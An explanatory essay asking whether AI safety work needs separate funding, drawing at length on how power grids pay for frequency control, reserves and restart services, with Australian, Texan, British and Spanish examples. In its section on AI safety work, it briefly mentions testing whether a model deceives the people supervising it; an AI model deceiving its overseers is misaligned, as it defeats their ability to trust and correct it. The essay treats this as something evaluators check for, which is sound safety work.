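# Does AI safety work need its own funding, as electricity grid support services do?

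## What does a power grid need besides energy, and what is being compared with AI?

Ancillary services are the services other than energy that keep an electricity grid stable, such as frequency control, reserves, voltage support and the ability to restart after a blackout. Power stations earn most of their money from selling energy, which does not pay them for these services, so most grids either require them or buy them separately. Companies that sell access to advanced AI models may have a similar gap in their income. Their customers pay for answers and finished tasks, but it is much less clear that anyone pays for finding out whether a model is dangerous, watching how people use it and dealing with the damage when something goes wrong. That work may also need its own funding.

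### Power, energy and frequency

A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a power station delivers energy. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is a unit of energy, the amount that one megawatt delivers in an hour. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, gives the household example of a kilowatt-hour, which is 1,000 watts for one hour or 100 watts for ten. Wholesale markets trade mainly in megawatt-hours, but the grid's stability depends on the megawatts delivered from second to second. A company can deliver every megawatt-hour it sold for the day without helping to stabilize the grid in the two seconds after a rival's plant fails.

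Those seconds matter because the wires themselves store almost nothing. Generators have to supply whatever customers draw at the moment they draw it, and any mismatch shows up in the machinery. In a conventional power station, steam or water pushes a heavy rotor round while the electrical load drags against it. Engineers write the balance as the swing equation, which Rebours explains in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Markets for Frequency and Voltage Control Ancillary Services* (2008). For a rotor with moment of inertia *J* turning at speed *ω*:

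*J ω* (d*ω*/d*t*) = mechanical power in − electrical power out − losses

When customers switch on more appliances, the electrical power going out rises, the right-hand side turns negative and the rotor slows. When they switch appliances off, the rotor speeds up.

Rotor speed sets the frequency of the current. Alternating current reverses direction many times a second, completing 60 cycles a second (60 hertz) in the United States and 50 in Europe and Australia. All the conventional generators on a connected grid turn in step, like cyclists on a tandem in Rebours's comparison, so the frequency is practically the same everywhere on the grid. A falling frequency means that demand exceeds supply across the grid, and a rising one means the reverse. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) balances the main Australian grid, and its *Guide to Ancillary Services in the National Electricity Market*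 (2023) gives a normal band of 49.85 to 50.15 hertz. In most of the United States, automatic breakers start disconnecting customers at 59.5 hertz, less than 1 percent below normal, and in Texas they start at 59.3.

### The support services

Denholm and colleagues imagine 30 identical 1,000 MW generators meeting 30,000 MW of demand when one of them breaks down. Customers still draw 30,000 MW, but fuel in the 29 remaining generators provides only 29,000 MW. The missing 1,000 MW comes from the motion of their rotors, about 34 MW from each.

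That stored motion is inertia. Together the 29 rotors hold about 115 gigawatt-seconds of energy, enough to supply one gigawatt (1,000 MW) for 115 seconds if they could run down to a standstill, but the frequency would be out of bounds almost at once. One second after a loss of 1,000 MW, the rotors have given up less than 1 percent of their energy and the frequency is already down to about 59.7 hertz. After about two seconds, if nothing else happens, it reaches 59.5 and the breakers begin to cut people off. A loss of 2,000 MW leaves about one second, and a loss of 500 MW leaves more than six, once the calculation allows for motors that draw less power as they slow down.

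Inertia gives the grid time to respond to an imbalance but does not correct it. A generator provides the same inertia at 600 MW of output as at 1,000 MW, because it only has to be connected and spinning, and its operator cannot increase it. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect through power electronics and do not inherently provide inertia, but these electronics can react to a fall in frequency much faster than a steam valve can, which reduces how much inertia the grid needs.

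That time allows for a fast automatic response. A device called a governor senses the drop in frequency and opens a valve to let more steam or water into the turbine, without waiting for an instruction from the control room. This works only if the generator was running below full output. The owner therefore has to leave idle some capacity that could have earned money by producing energy, since, as Rebours notes, a company can commit a given megawatt either to selling energy or to providing this response, but not to both.

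Slower reserves then take over, bring the frequency back to normal and free the fast response for the next failure. AEMO buys services in ten markets for frequency control alone. Eight of these cover four response speeds, each with a "raise" version for a shortage of power and a "lower" version for a surplus. The one-second and six-second services stop a sudden change, the sixty-second services steady the frequency, and the five-minute services bring it back to normal. The other two markets, a raise and lower pair called regulation, correct the small mismatches that occur all day, with the control room signalling generators to adjust their output.

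Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure in the wires, has to be managed more locally. Generators and other equipment hold it steady by producing or absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth without doing useful work. The synchronous condenser, one of the machines on AEMO's list, can do this without generating any energy for the market, so a market that paid only for megawatt-hours would pay its owner nothing.

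Restart services help bring the grid back after a blackout. One power station has to start without outside electricity and energise the grid for the others. Alternatively, a station may detect the collapse, disconnect from the grid and keep running to power its own equipment until the operator can use it. AEMO pays the owners for being available and for annual tests as well as for actual use.

Paying separately for this work is newer than the work itself. Pollitt and Anaya (2019), in *Competition in Markets for Ancillary Services*, describe ancillary services as traditional by-products of energy production at large power stations. One company usually owned thestations, the wires and the customer accounts, and it looked after stability as part of the job. Nobody had to treat stability as something to buy until governments broke these companies up.

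Ancillary services have usually cost much less than the energy itself. Pollitt and Anaya cite a study that put most of Britain's ancillary services at 2 percent of the value of the wholesale energy market in 2015 and forecast 25 percent by 2030 as wind and solar spread. In Australia, frequency control stayed cheap in 2025 apart from local spikes in South Australia, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026*.

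### Two meanings of "energy-only"

The electricity industry's term "energy-only market" is easily misunderstood. Strictly, it means a market with no payment for capacity as such. France, Poland, Italy and the United Kingdom have capacity mechanisms, which pay the owners of power stations to be available when supplies are short. In an energy-only market, owners have to recover the cost of building a plant mostly from the price of energy, including very high prices during shortages.

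Texas is the usual American example. Its system operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), says in a monthly bulletin that generators there earn money for the electricity they deliver, "not for simply being available". Yet in the same bulletin ERCOT describes reserves, called ancillary services, that it buys a day ahead and that cost $6.24 million for September 2025 (ERCOT, 2025). In May 2026 it spent $17.64 million on them in the day-ahead market (ERCOT, 2026). In July 2026 the state's utility commission approved another standing reserve product, which the legislature had ordered.

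Australia similarly pays for grid support services in a market described as "energy-only". Mallesons, in *NEM Review Final Report released*, a law firm's briefing, reports that a government-backed panel confirmed the energy-only design in December 2025. But the country's electricity rules, as reproduced in AEMC's *Directions Paper 2 Indicative mark up of the NER* (2023), describe ancillary services as "essential to the management of power system security". Under those rules, the operator buys some of these services through the spot market itself. The consultancy Frontier Economics, in *Energy Market Design with Capacity Mechanisms*, concedes that "energy-only" is at best shorthand, since plants that help with voltage and frequency are paid for being available.

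The comparison with AI uses "energy-only market" in a second, simpler sense, to mean a market in which megawatt-hours are the only thing anyone sells. This model is a thought experiment about what generators would do if nobody required or bought anything else. Neither Texas nor Australia works this way, so it would be a mistake to cite either as proof that a grid can run on energy sales alone, or to blame the model for what goes wrong in them.

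Paying for a service separately doesn't settle how much of it to buy, and Texas may be buying too much. McDonald (2026), director of the market's independent monitor, reports in the presentation *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT* that the reserves available to the Texas grid averaged about 5,000 MW from 2016 to 2022 and over 11,000 MW in 2025, with most of the increase coming from new solar and storage. McDonald argues that ERCOT, the grid operator, still sets its purchasing targets well above the point at which adding reserves stops making blackouts less likely. ERCOT answers that it needs a larger cushion because some generation depends on the weather and batteries run down. McDonald replies that if those risks were large, shortages would be happening more often, but they have become much rarer.

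### What AI companies sell, and what counts as safety work

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sell access to those models mainly through subscriptions and metered use. Subscribers, both individuals and businesses, pay a regular fee for a chat or coding assistant. Other companies connect their own software to a model and pay for what they use, usually by the token, a fragment of text that may be a short word or part of a long one. The token is the industry's closest equivalent to a megawatt-hour, since developers can count it and price it. Customers' bills have no separate charge for checking the model for dangerous behaviour.

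Safety work here covers four activities. Testing means trying to find out, before harm results, what a model can and will do, such as whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or whether it deceives the people supervising it. The developer's staff or outside evaluators may do this. Monitoring means watching models in use, typically with automated filters that flag suspicious activity and people who review the flags. Incident response means tracing the cause after something goes wrong, closing an account or withdrawing a model if necessary, and warning whoever is affected. Safety researchers look for ways to make models less likely to cause harm, for instance by training them to be honest or by examining their internal workings.

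Capability research aims to make models more capable, and it overlaps with safety work. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions faithfully makes it safer and easier to sell, so a company could fairly count the cost as either safety or capability spending.

The four activities correspond only partly to grid services. Incident response is a lot like reserve, because much of its value lies in being ready. Monitoring does a similar job to the sensors that track grid frequency, and testing is somewhat like the annual trial of a restart generator. Safety research has no obvious counterpart, because no operator buys the invention of a safer kind of power station as an ancillary service. If the comparison works at all, it must be because the incentives are similar.

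### The argument in short

Stripped down, the case for treating AI safety work like grid support services runs as follows.

1. Some services that an industry needs in order to run safely earn no revenue of their own.
2. Firms that earn money only from their main product provide too little of those services.
3. Power grids solved this problem with separate arrangements, either obligations on generators or payments apart from the sale of energy.
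4. Frontier AI is like a power grid in the respects that make the first two claims true.

*Conclusion:* safety work at frontier developers needs separate arrangements too, and perhaps its own source of money.

A gap in revenue does not by itself show that a new fund is the right way to fill it, since grids have sometimes just ordered generators to provide support services. A service can also be paid for without having a separate price. Airlines, for example, include safety in the fare, and they have a reason to provide it because passengers who doubted an airline's safety would fly with another.

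Economists and engineers have written at length about ancillary services, and other people argue about how much AI companies spend on safety, but there is no established literature comparing the two. The analogy therefore depends on what the two subjects have in common.

Some of the power literature weakens the case for separate funding. Pollitt and Anaya reject the idea, which they say is fashionable among electrical engineers, that electricity is unusual in needing constant attention to stability and quality. Card networks also have to be fast and accurate, and internet providers have to guard against lost data. They observe that most industries handle such needs by carrying spare capacity or turning some demand away, without a formal market. An industry can therefore badly need this kind of work and still manage it within firms.

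A frontier developer that trains, sells and monitors its own model resembles the old integrated electricity company, which had little need for a separate market in grid stability. But frontier developers compete with one another, while an integrated company typically had no competitors in its territory. The harm from one developer's model can also fall on people who were never its customers, much as one generator's failure lowers the frequency for everyone on the grid.

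## Why does selling energy not pay for frequency control?

The owner of a power plant earns money on every megawatt-hour it sells, but cannot bill the grid's users for helping to hold the frequency steady, even though all of them benefit. Helping also costs the owner money, through lost sales or wear on the machinery. A company that considers only its own profits will therefore often provide less of the service than would be worth having.

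### One frequency for everyone

A steady frequency is close to a pure public good, meaning that sellers cannot easily keep anyone from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. When a factory's motors benefit from a steady 50 hertz, the hospital next door benefits no less. The system operator can disconnect a customer who has not paid, but that cuts off the customer's energy as well. It cannot deliver 50 hertz to people who paid for stability and 49.8 hertz to their neighbours. Prakash, in *Balance of Power*, a doctoral thesis on the Australian grid, calls frequency control a public good and links this to the common preference for having one central operator arrange it.

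The term "public good" fits grid frequency better than it fits the equipment that keeps the frequency stable. A spare megawatt is a private good. Its owner can sell it as energy instead, and while it is covering one failure it isn't available for the next. Users also share a frequency only while the lines between them are working. If a storm cuts the connection between two regions, each region has its own frequency, and reserve in one can't help the other.

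A plant owner who is paid only for energy may sell it even when holding some capacity in reserve would be worth more to the system. Suppose a plant costs $30 to run for each megawatt-hour and sells its output at $50. If the owner holds back 10 MW as reserve, it gives up a $20 margin on 10 megawatt-hours every hour, or $200 an hour. Suppose also that the reserve saves the system $2,000 an hour by making blackouts and equipment damage less likely, and that 20 parties, including the owner, share this saving equally. The owner's share is $100, which is less than the $200 it would give up, so it sells the energy. The 20 parties together are then $1,800 an hour worse off than if it had held the reserve.

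In general, an owner who receives a share *s* of a total benefit *B* will hold back *Q* megawatts for an hour only if

*s* × *B* > *Q* × (energy price − running cost)

With these numbers, an owner would provide the reserve only if its share of the benefit exceeded a tenth. An integrated company that bore all the costs of a blackout would receive the whole benefit, so it would provide the reserve without being asked. A large company with 15 percent of the benefit would also provide it, because it would gain $300 by doing so, and everyone else would get their share without paying.

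The 20 parties could try to agree to split the $200, so that each pays $10 for a benefit worth $100. But each would do better still by letting the other 19 pay, because the frequency is just as steady for those who don't pay. This is called free riding, and it may also be a problem among competing AI developers. A real grid has thousands or millions of parties, so voluntary payment is even less likely to work.

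The result also depends on the energy price. At $35 a megawatt-hour, the owner gives up only $50 an hour, less than its $100 share, so it holds the capacity back willingly. At $150, it would give up $1,200 an hour, so it sells the energy instead. High prices usually mean supplies are short, so voluntary reserve tends to disappear when the grid has the least spare capacity.

Lost sales are not always the main cost, however. Some plants run below full output anyway, perhaps because cheaper plants are meeting most of the demand. They can respond without giving up any sales, so their main costs are the extra wear and lost efficiency from repeatedly changing output. The argument from lost sales is strongest for plants that are cheap to run, in hours when supply is tight.

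### Seconds against minutes

How fast the frequency starts to fall after a failure depends on the size of the loss and on the energy stored in the grid's inertia:

rate of fall = lost power × nominal frequency ÷ (2 × stored energy)

If a grid running at 50 hertz stores 100,000 MW-seconds of energy and loses 1,000 MW of generation, its frequency begins to drop by 1,000 × 50 ÷ 200,000, or 0.25 hertz per second. The frequency leaves Australia's normal band, which ends at 49.85 hertz, after 0.6 seconds. If nothing slowed the fall, it would pass 49 hertz after about four seconds.

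The formula follows from the swing equation. A rotor's energy of motion *E* is ½*J ω*², so the term *J ω* in that equation equals 2*E*/*ω*. If the lost power is the only imbalance, speed falls at a rate of lost power × *ω* ÷ (2*E*). Frequency is proportional to speed, so it follows the same formula, with frequency in place of *ω*. The 2 appears because energy depends on the square of speed, so a rotor that loses 1 percent of its energy slows by only about half a percent.

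Engineers also use the formula in reverse to work out how much stored energy they need. *Cost Allocation for Inertia and Frequency Response Ancillary Services* (Matamala, Badesa and colleagues, 2023) does this for Britain, where the largest single loss it allows for is 1,800 MW. To keep the initial fall in frequency below 0.5 hertz per second, for example, the operator would need at least 90,000 MW-seconds of energy in the spinning machines.

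The size of that largest loss depends little on how much energy people buy. Matamala and colleagues point out that customers' demand determines how much energy the grid needs, while the grid needs this kind of support because a big plant or connection might fail. Energy revenue can double over a year while the biggest plant stays the same size. It can also fall on a mild, windy night when few heavy machines are turning and the frequency is most easily disturbed.

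Energy prices also change too slowly. In Australia, AEMO calculates prices and output instructions every five minutes from a forecast of demand. When a plant fails, the current price is still based on a forecast that assumed the plant was running. The next price may well be higher, but by then the governors have either stopped the fall in frequency or failed to.

A plant also earns very little from the energy it delivers when it responds. If the plant in the earlier example releases its 10 MW of reserve for 30 seconds, it delivers about 0.08 megawatt-hours, which sells for $4.17 and leaves about $1.67 after running costs. To recover the $200 it gave up by holding back for an hour, it would need 120 such calls in that hour, which would mean running at full output the whole time with nothing in reserve.

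A plant may earn nothing for small corrections near 50 hertz. If it produces 2 MW more than usual for 20 seconds and then 2 MW less than usual for the next 20, it delivers the same energy over five minutes as a plant that did not respond to the frequency. A meter that records only the total gives the same reading for both.

Faster metering could solve part of this. A price that changed every second and rose sharply whenever the frequency dipped would reward a quick response, but it would in effect be a price for frequency control. Someone would still have to decide how much each hundredth of a hertz is worth, since no customer can buy a steadier frequency individually. Even with such a price, the plant's owner would have to decide in advance whether to keep spare capacity and how to set the governor, because the response has to be automatic. That decision depends on what the owner expects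 to earn over months, most of which will pass without a serious failure.

### Missing money is a different problem

A better-known complaint about energy-only markets, in the strict sense, is "missing money", which concerns the cost of building power stations. Frontier Economics explains that in an ordinary hour the running cost of the most expensive plant needed sets the price for everyone. Plants that are cheaper to run make a margin, but the most expensive one earns nothing towards its construction. It can recover that cost only in hours of shortage, when the price rises until some customers would rather use less.

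If a government caps prices in those hours, or investors expect it to step in, companies lose some of this income and build too few plants. Until recently, for example, Bulgaria and Greece capped prices far below the value customers place on keeping their supply. Governments can raise the cap or pay plant owners separately for having capacity available.

Neither remedy would fix frequency control. Missing money affects whether enough power stations will exist in five years, but frequency control depends on how existing ones respond within seconds. A higher cap would make holding back power more expensive. If the price reached $5,000 a megawatt-hour in a shortage, keeping 10 MW in reserve would cost the owner in the earlier example $49,700 an hour. A capacity payment might leave the grid with more plants and so more spare capacity, which would help a little. But a plant can be available, and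 collect the payment, even if its governor is set not to respond to frequency.

Spare capacity is also partly a public good. When a shortage forces the operator to cut off a district, it cannot keep supplying the customers there who would have paid more to stay connected. Frontier Economics cautions, though, that low profits are not necessarily evidence of a failed market. They may only mean that companies built too many plants, and investors should bear that risk themselves. The same caution applies when a company in any industry says that its main product does not bring in enough to pay for something useful.

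### Australia drops the obligation and brings it back

Australia has come close to testing this. Until 2001 its generators had to correct small movements in frequency automatically. That year the country ended the requirement and opened markets for frequency services. The markets paid for primary frequency response, the fast automatic reaction of governors and similar controls, but only outside the normal frequency band. Inside the band, responding became voluntary.

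Over time many owners stopped providing this response. *Mandatory primary frequency response* (2020), a decision by AEMC, the commission that makes the market's rules, describes how. Some owners widened the deadband, the range around 50 hertz within which a governor does not respond. Others replaced mechanical governors with digital ones, which made the response easy to change, or added a second controller that weakened it. Many new wind and solar farms connected with settings that made them respond only to the most serious deviations.

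Nobody paid owners directly for responding inside the band, and many thought responding would cost them money. AEMO charged companies for regulation, the slower service that corrects everyday mismatches, partly according to how far their plants strayed from their instructed output, and a governor that reacts to frequency makes a plant stray. The formula gave credit for straying in a helpful direction, but it averaged the results over five minutes, added them up over 28 days and combined all of a company's plants. Prakash reports that several generators turned off their response because they believed following instructions exactly would keep their regulation charges down.

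As some plants stopped correcting the frequency, the rest had to adjust their output more often. This caused more wear, which gave their owners a stronger reason to stop as well.

Frequency control worsened, as the theory predicts. AEMO compared readings from 2005 and 2018 and found that the frequency strayed further from 50 hertz in 2018, both on the mainland and in Tasmania. It also left the normal band more often, in many cases without any sudden failure to explain it. But the decline was slow. Control was still much better in 2005, four years after the obligation ended, than in 2018, so many owners must have kept responding for years without direct payment. Old mechanical governors, which were harder to adjust, may be part of the reason.

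The consequences became clear on 25 August 2018, when lightning cut the connection between Queensland and New South Wales. Queensland had been sending about 900 MW south, and losing that supply left the other mainland states short of power. South Australia, already exporting about 200 MW, sent over 200 MW more as the frequency fell, and the surge triggered an emergency scheme that disconnected South Australia too. Queensland and South Australia now had too much power, while New South Wales and Victoria had too little, so automatic switches cut off customers in New South Wales and Victoria.

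Several large generators responded at first, but their own control systems then steered them back towards their instructed output. AEMO blamed the slow recovery and the disconnections partly on weak primary response. It also found that the reserve it had paid for was in the wrong places, since more than half of the fast and slow raise reserve that New South Wales and Victoria needed was in the two states that had just separated from them. The lack of payment for primary response therefore only partly explains the disconnections.

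In 2019 AEMO then tried buying more regulation, a service it already paid for. It raised the minimum amount several times, but frequency inside the normal band did not improve significantly. Frequency services made up less than 1 percent of total market costs in 2015, but between 1 and 2 percent in half of the quarters from 2017 to 2020. The extra money did little good because it went to regulation, which follows signals from a control room and could not replace thousands of small, immediate corrections by the plants themselves.

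In March 2020 the AEMC restored the obligation, effective 4 June. Under the settings that followed, large generators have to respond when the frequency is more than 0.015 hertz from 50 hertz, a tenth of the distance to the edge of the normal band. They do not have to keep capacity spare, because the commission thought the cost of requiring it would probably outweigh the benefit. The commission also did not compensate owners for upgrading their equipment. It expected most upgrades to be cheap, and let owners apply for exemptions where they were not.

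Frequency control improved within months. Generators began changing their settings in late September 2020, and many had reached their final settings by the end of October. AEMO's *Enduring PFR requirements for the NEM* (2021) describes "drastic improvements to frequency performance" over this period. AEMO had tracked the standard deviation of the mainland frequency, which measures how widely it varies, since 2009. Its preliminary analysis found that the frequency was steadier within the normal band and left it less often.

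This is good evidence that equipment had not been the obstacle. Much of the improvement came from large conventional power stations that could already respond and needed only different settings. The first remedy to work was an order that provided no new money, which matters for the comparison with AI.

The episode is a less clean test of the lost-sales argument because owners had gone unpaid and had also believed that responding would raise their bills. We therefore cannot tell from the record how far they would have withdrawn for lack of payment alone. The 2020 rule also did not require them to keep spare capacity, so it did not make them give up any energy sales. Prakash suggests that the early success may have depended on capacity that generators kept spare for other reasons, such as protecting themselves against a breakdown that would leave them unable to meet their contracts. Wind and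 solar power had also pushed some expensive plants below full output. As large coal stations close, this spare capacity may shrink, and the owners who still keep some will have to provide more of the frequency control.

Generating companies opposed the rule, arguing that unpaid service went against market principles and would be inefficient. AEMO and the transmission companies answered that if nearly every plant responds, no single plant has to do much. The AEMC partly agreed with the generating companies. It accepted an unpaid obligation only as a stopgap, expiring in June 2023, to allow time to design some form of reward. By 2021 it had signalled that the obligation would stay, with payments added. An obligation can make owners switch on the equipment they already have, but it gives them little reason to invest in better equipment.

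The payments began in 2025. AEMO (2025) announced in June that plants that harm the frequency would now pay those that help it, in what it calls a "zero-sum system". According to a presentation from that March (AEMO, 2025), it adds up the plants' helpful contributions in each five-minute interval and values them according to the cost of regulation in that interval. It meters each large plant every four seconds and judges it by how far it departed from its instructed output and whether the departure helped. Households and other small customers, who are not metered this way, share the remainder in proportion to the energy they use.

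The scheme deals with two of the faults described earlier. Its four-second readings pick up corrections that cancel out in a five-minute energy total, and an owner can now earn money by straying in the direction that helps frequency. But it pays only for movement, so an owner with a profitable plant still has to decide whether the payments are worth the energy sales it gives up by keeping room to increase output.

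It is harder to say whether the payments have made the frequency steadier. The market-watching site WattClarity has logged individual frequency swings since the payments began. Its log *Extending the tabulated history of significant (Frequency and/or AggROT) events* lists a rise in the mainland frequency to 50.152 hertz on 11 November 2025, just outside the normal band, and a dip to 49.864 hertz, just inside it, four days later. On 5 August 2026 the frequency fell to 49.825 hertz, according to WattClarity's *Mainland Frequency Wednesday 5th August 2026, how low and when* (2026). Such events also happened before the payments started, and these few are not enough to show a trend.

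A fair test would compare the whole spread of frequency readings in the year before June 2025 with the year after. AEMO publishes the data on its *Frequency and time deviation monitoring* page, which has annual files going back to 2010 and weekly reports for 2026. Even a clear improvement would show only what payments add to an existing obligation, not whether payments alone could have controlled frequency.

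### The American rule

Primary frequency response declined in the United States too. American markets pay for regulation and for slower reserves, but Prakash notes that they generally leave primary response out of the reserves that electricity suppliers must provide or buy. In 2018 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity, issued Order 842, requiring newly connecting generators to operate equipment that responds to any frequency deviation of more than 0.036 hertz from the normal 60.

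That is looser than Australia's 0.015 hertz or the 0.010 to 0.015 hertz usual in continental Europe, but far tighter than the 0.15 hertz at which Australia's paid response began. The bigger difference is that Australia's obligation covered existing power stations and changed their behaviour within months. Order 842 applies to new connections, so its effect depends on how quickly new plants replace old ones.

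## How do grids obtain support services, and who pays?

Grid operators get support services from power plants in three main ways. They can make the service a condition of connecting to the grid and pay nothing for it, as Australia did in 2020 and the United States did for new plants in 2018. They can sign contracts with particular plants, often after a tender. Or they can buy the service in a short-term market that they clear together with the energy market. Separate payment is therefore only one way to fill the gap in revenue, and many grids mix all three.

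### Orders, contracts and markets

An unpaid duty works well when nearly every plant already has the equipment. Nobody has to hold an auction or calculate a payment, though owners will try to recover their costs in the price of energy. But an unpaid duty gives owners little incentive to invest, as in Australia, and a uniform duty applies even to plants for which the service is expensive.

Contracts suit services that few plants can provide or that need new equipment. Restart after a blackout is the standard example, since the operator needs only a few suitable stations but must know years ahead that they will be available. A short-term market suits reserve, because many plants can offer it and its cost changes with the price of energy.

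The operator can also provide support services itself with its own equipment. Pollitt and Anaya analyze this choice using a question the economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937, which was why firms make some things and buy others. Buying works when the product is well defined, demand is large enough to justify setting up a market, and many suppliers compete. Energy meets these conditions, but many support services do not. Voltage support, for example, has to come from nearby, so the operator may have only one or two plants to choose from. The list of products is also partly the result of historical chance. Britain's operator was buying around 30 of them in 2016 and later cut the number to 22.

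Pollitt and Anaya report that PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, uses markets for frequency regulation and reserves but pays for other services, such as restarting the grid after a blackout, according to their cost.

### Clearing energy and reserve together

A joint market solves the problem of lost sales. Suppose customers need 150 MW of energy for an hour and the operator wants 20 MW of reserve. Plants A and B can provide either, but Plant C is too slow to count as reserve. The operator looks for the cheapest combination that meets both needs.

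| Plant | Capacity | Running cost per MWh | Energy sold | Reserve held | Profit for the hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 MW | $20 | 100 MW | 0 | $7,000 |
| B | 60 MW | $50 | 40 MW | 20 MW | $2,400 |
| C | 100 MW | $90 | 10 MW | 0 | $0 |

A and B have 160 MW between them, but energy and reserve together take 170 MW, so C has to produce the last 10 MW. If demand rose by one megawatt, C would supply it, so the energy price is C's cost, $90. If the reserve requirement rose by one megawatt, B would meet it by producing one megawatt less. That would save $50, and C would replace the lost output for $90, so the reserve price is the difference, $40. A could hold back a megawatt instead, but replacing its cheaper output would add $70 to the total cost.

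B makes $40 on each megawatt it sells as energy ($90 minus its running cost of $50) and $40 on each megawatt it holds back. It therefore has no reason to prefer one over the other or to resist the operator's instructions. If B had to sell its reserve in an earlier, separate auction, it would have to guess the energy price and might regret the sale.

If the operator needed only 5 MW of reserve, the reserve price would be zero, because A and B would meet the demand and B would still have 10 MW to spare. Free reserve of this kind also reduced the effects of Australia's unpaid rule.

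The $800 that the operator pays B understates what reserve costs customers. Without a reserve requirement, B would set the energy price at $50, and customers would pay $7,500 for energy instead of $13,500. Including the $800, the requirement raises their bill by $6,800 but running costs by only $400. The other $6,400 is profit for A and B. The difference is so large here because C is much more expensive than B, but the accounts of a real market can also understate the cost of reserve in this way.

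### Readiness, results and the size of the order

A grid operator can pay a plant for being available, for what it does, or for both. Reserve against a large failure needs payment for availability, because it goes unused in most hours. Regulation can be paid for by performance, because the plants providing it adjust their output all the time and some do it much better than others.

American markets used to pay for regulation largely by the megawatt of capacity offered. Suppose a battery and a steam plant each offer 10 MW. Over an hour, the battery follows the control signal closely and moves up and down by a total of 200 MW, while the steam plant moves by 50 MW. If they are paid only for capacity, they earn the same. In 2011 FERC, the federal regulator, issued Order 755, which required the organized markets it oversees to add a performance payment based on the amount of movement, adjusted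 for accuracy. The capacity payment must also cover the energy sales a plant gives up. At 20 cents per megawatt of movement, the battery would earn an extra $40 and the steam plant $10, before any deduction for inaccuracy.

The operator also has to decide how much to buy. The usual rule, the N-1 standard, is to hold enough to survive the sudden loss of the largest single unit. *Who should pay for frequency-containment ancillary services?* (Badesa, Matamala and Strbac, 2023) illustrates this with a simplified model of the British grid. With 100,000 MW-seconds of stored energy, losing 1,800 MW pushed the frequency below 49.2 hertz, the point at which Britain starts disconnecting customers. With twice the stored energy, the frequency stayed above that level. Cutting the loss to 1,200 MW helped even more than the effect of extra stored energy might suggest, because a small loss does little harm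 even to a grid with little stored energy.

Badesa and colleagues point out that no company can opt out of this protection, because everyone shares the same frequency. A regulator and an operator have to set the level of reliability for all companies, even where competition sets the price.

The N-1 standard also rests on the assumption that two units will almost never fail at the same time. That is reasonable for breakdowns inside separate power stations, but much less so when a grid disturbance reaches many plants at once.

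### Splitting the bill

For a long time, support services cost too little for anyone to care much how operators divided the bill. Texas spent $6.24 million on day-ahead reserves for September 2025. Its customers use more than 40 million megawatt-hours in such a month, so the reserves cost about 15 cents per megawatt-hour, or around half a percent of an energy price of $30 per megawatt-hour. Australia's frequency services often made up between 1 and 2 percent of market costs.

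Spain's bill is much larger, though it covers a broader category than the Texan and Australian figures, so the three are not strictly comparable. Morão (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, reports that the cost of Spain's constraint mechanism rose from €240 million in 2019 to €1.2 billion in 2024. Under that mechanism, the operator changes which plants run to keep the grid within its limits, including its voltage limits. With mainland demand of about 230 million megawatt-hours and an average price near €63, the 2024 cost was roughly 8 percent of the value of wholesale energy. Morão also cites an estimate that Spain's support costs rise by about 4.5 cents per megawatt-hour for every euro that the day-ahead price falls. Cheap wind and solar power therefore increases support costs as a share of energy value, because it raises those costs while lowering the price of energy.

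Most countries spread the cost of frequency services over all users. Britain, for example, adds a flat charge to consumers' bills. Badesa and colleagues prefer to charge those who create the need for a service, an approach called "causer pays". Their argument is based on incentives, not fairness. A household can't change the size of the biggest power station, but the company that builds one can choose a smaller unit or run it below full output when the grid is weak.

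Dividing the cost of reserve among generating units has been compared to dividing the cost of a runway among aircraft. The largest aircraft determines how long the runway has to be, and smaller ones could use a shorter one. On a grid, the operator first buys the reserve it needs for the largest unit. It then calculates what it would have paid if the second largest unit had been the largest, then the third, and so on.

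Suppose a grid has three plants of 600, 1,200 and 1,800 MW. Covering the loss of the smallest would cost $6,000 an hour, the middle one $14,000 and the biggest $27,000. All three plants need the first $6,000 of protection, so each pays $2,000. The two larger plants split the next $8,000, and the biggest pays the last $13,000 alone. Their hourly bills are $2,000, $6,000 and $19,000.

A simpler rule would divide the $27,000 in proportion to size, giving bills of $4,500, $9,000 and $13,500. The two smaller plants would then subsidize the biggest. The rules also create different incentives. If the biggest plant shrank to 1,200 MW, the grid would save $13,000 an hour. Its owner would save all of that under the runway method, $7,900 under the proportional rule, and nothing under a flat charge on consumers.

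Badesa and colleagues describe Australia as the only country that charges for this kind of reserve by cause, with generators paying for protection against a lost generator and consumers paying for protection against a lost load. The main eastern grid uses proportional shares, while the smaller southwestern grid uses the runway method.

Consumers would still pay, because generating companies would add their share of the bill to energy prices. Badesa and colleagues expect the total to be lower, since companies would look for ways to reduce it, but their analysis is mostly qualitative and they do not measure the saving. Their method also ignores how often each plant fails. Strbac and Kirschen had earlier proposed counting this, so that a large but very reliable plant would pay less. Badesa and colleagues reject that proposal on practical grounds, so under their method, making a large plant more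 reliable would not reduce its owner's share of the bill.

### One buyer

An energy producer can expect to find buyers as long as people use electricity. A company that builds a battery to provide frequency response usually has one customer, the system operator, which defines the product and decides how much to buy. Pollitt and Anaya conclude that having a single buyer creates investment risk that wholesale energy markets do not have.

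Income from support services can change sharply within a few years. In South Australia, spending on frequency services averaged A$3.4 million a year from 2012 to 2014, according to Pollitt and Anaya, then rose above A$35 million after the state's last coal plant closed. Suppliers responded to the high prices, and the services' share of market turnover began to fall again, so a company that had invested at the peak would have earned less than it hoped.

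A single buyer can also buy the wrong amount, as the market monitor believes has happened in Texas, and suppliers have no other buyer who could correct the mistake. Pollitt and Anaya add that the parties choosing a service may not bear all the costs or receive all the benefits of their choice, so regulators have to watch how the operator buys as well as what it spends. They argue that the operator would sometimes do better to provide the service itself, or plan it together with energy and network investment, than to buy it in a market.

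### The Iberian blackout

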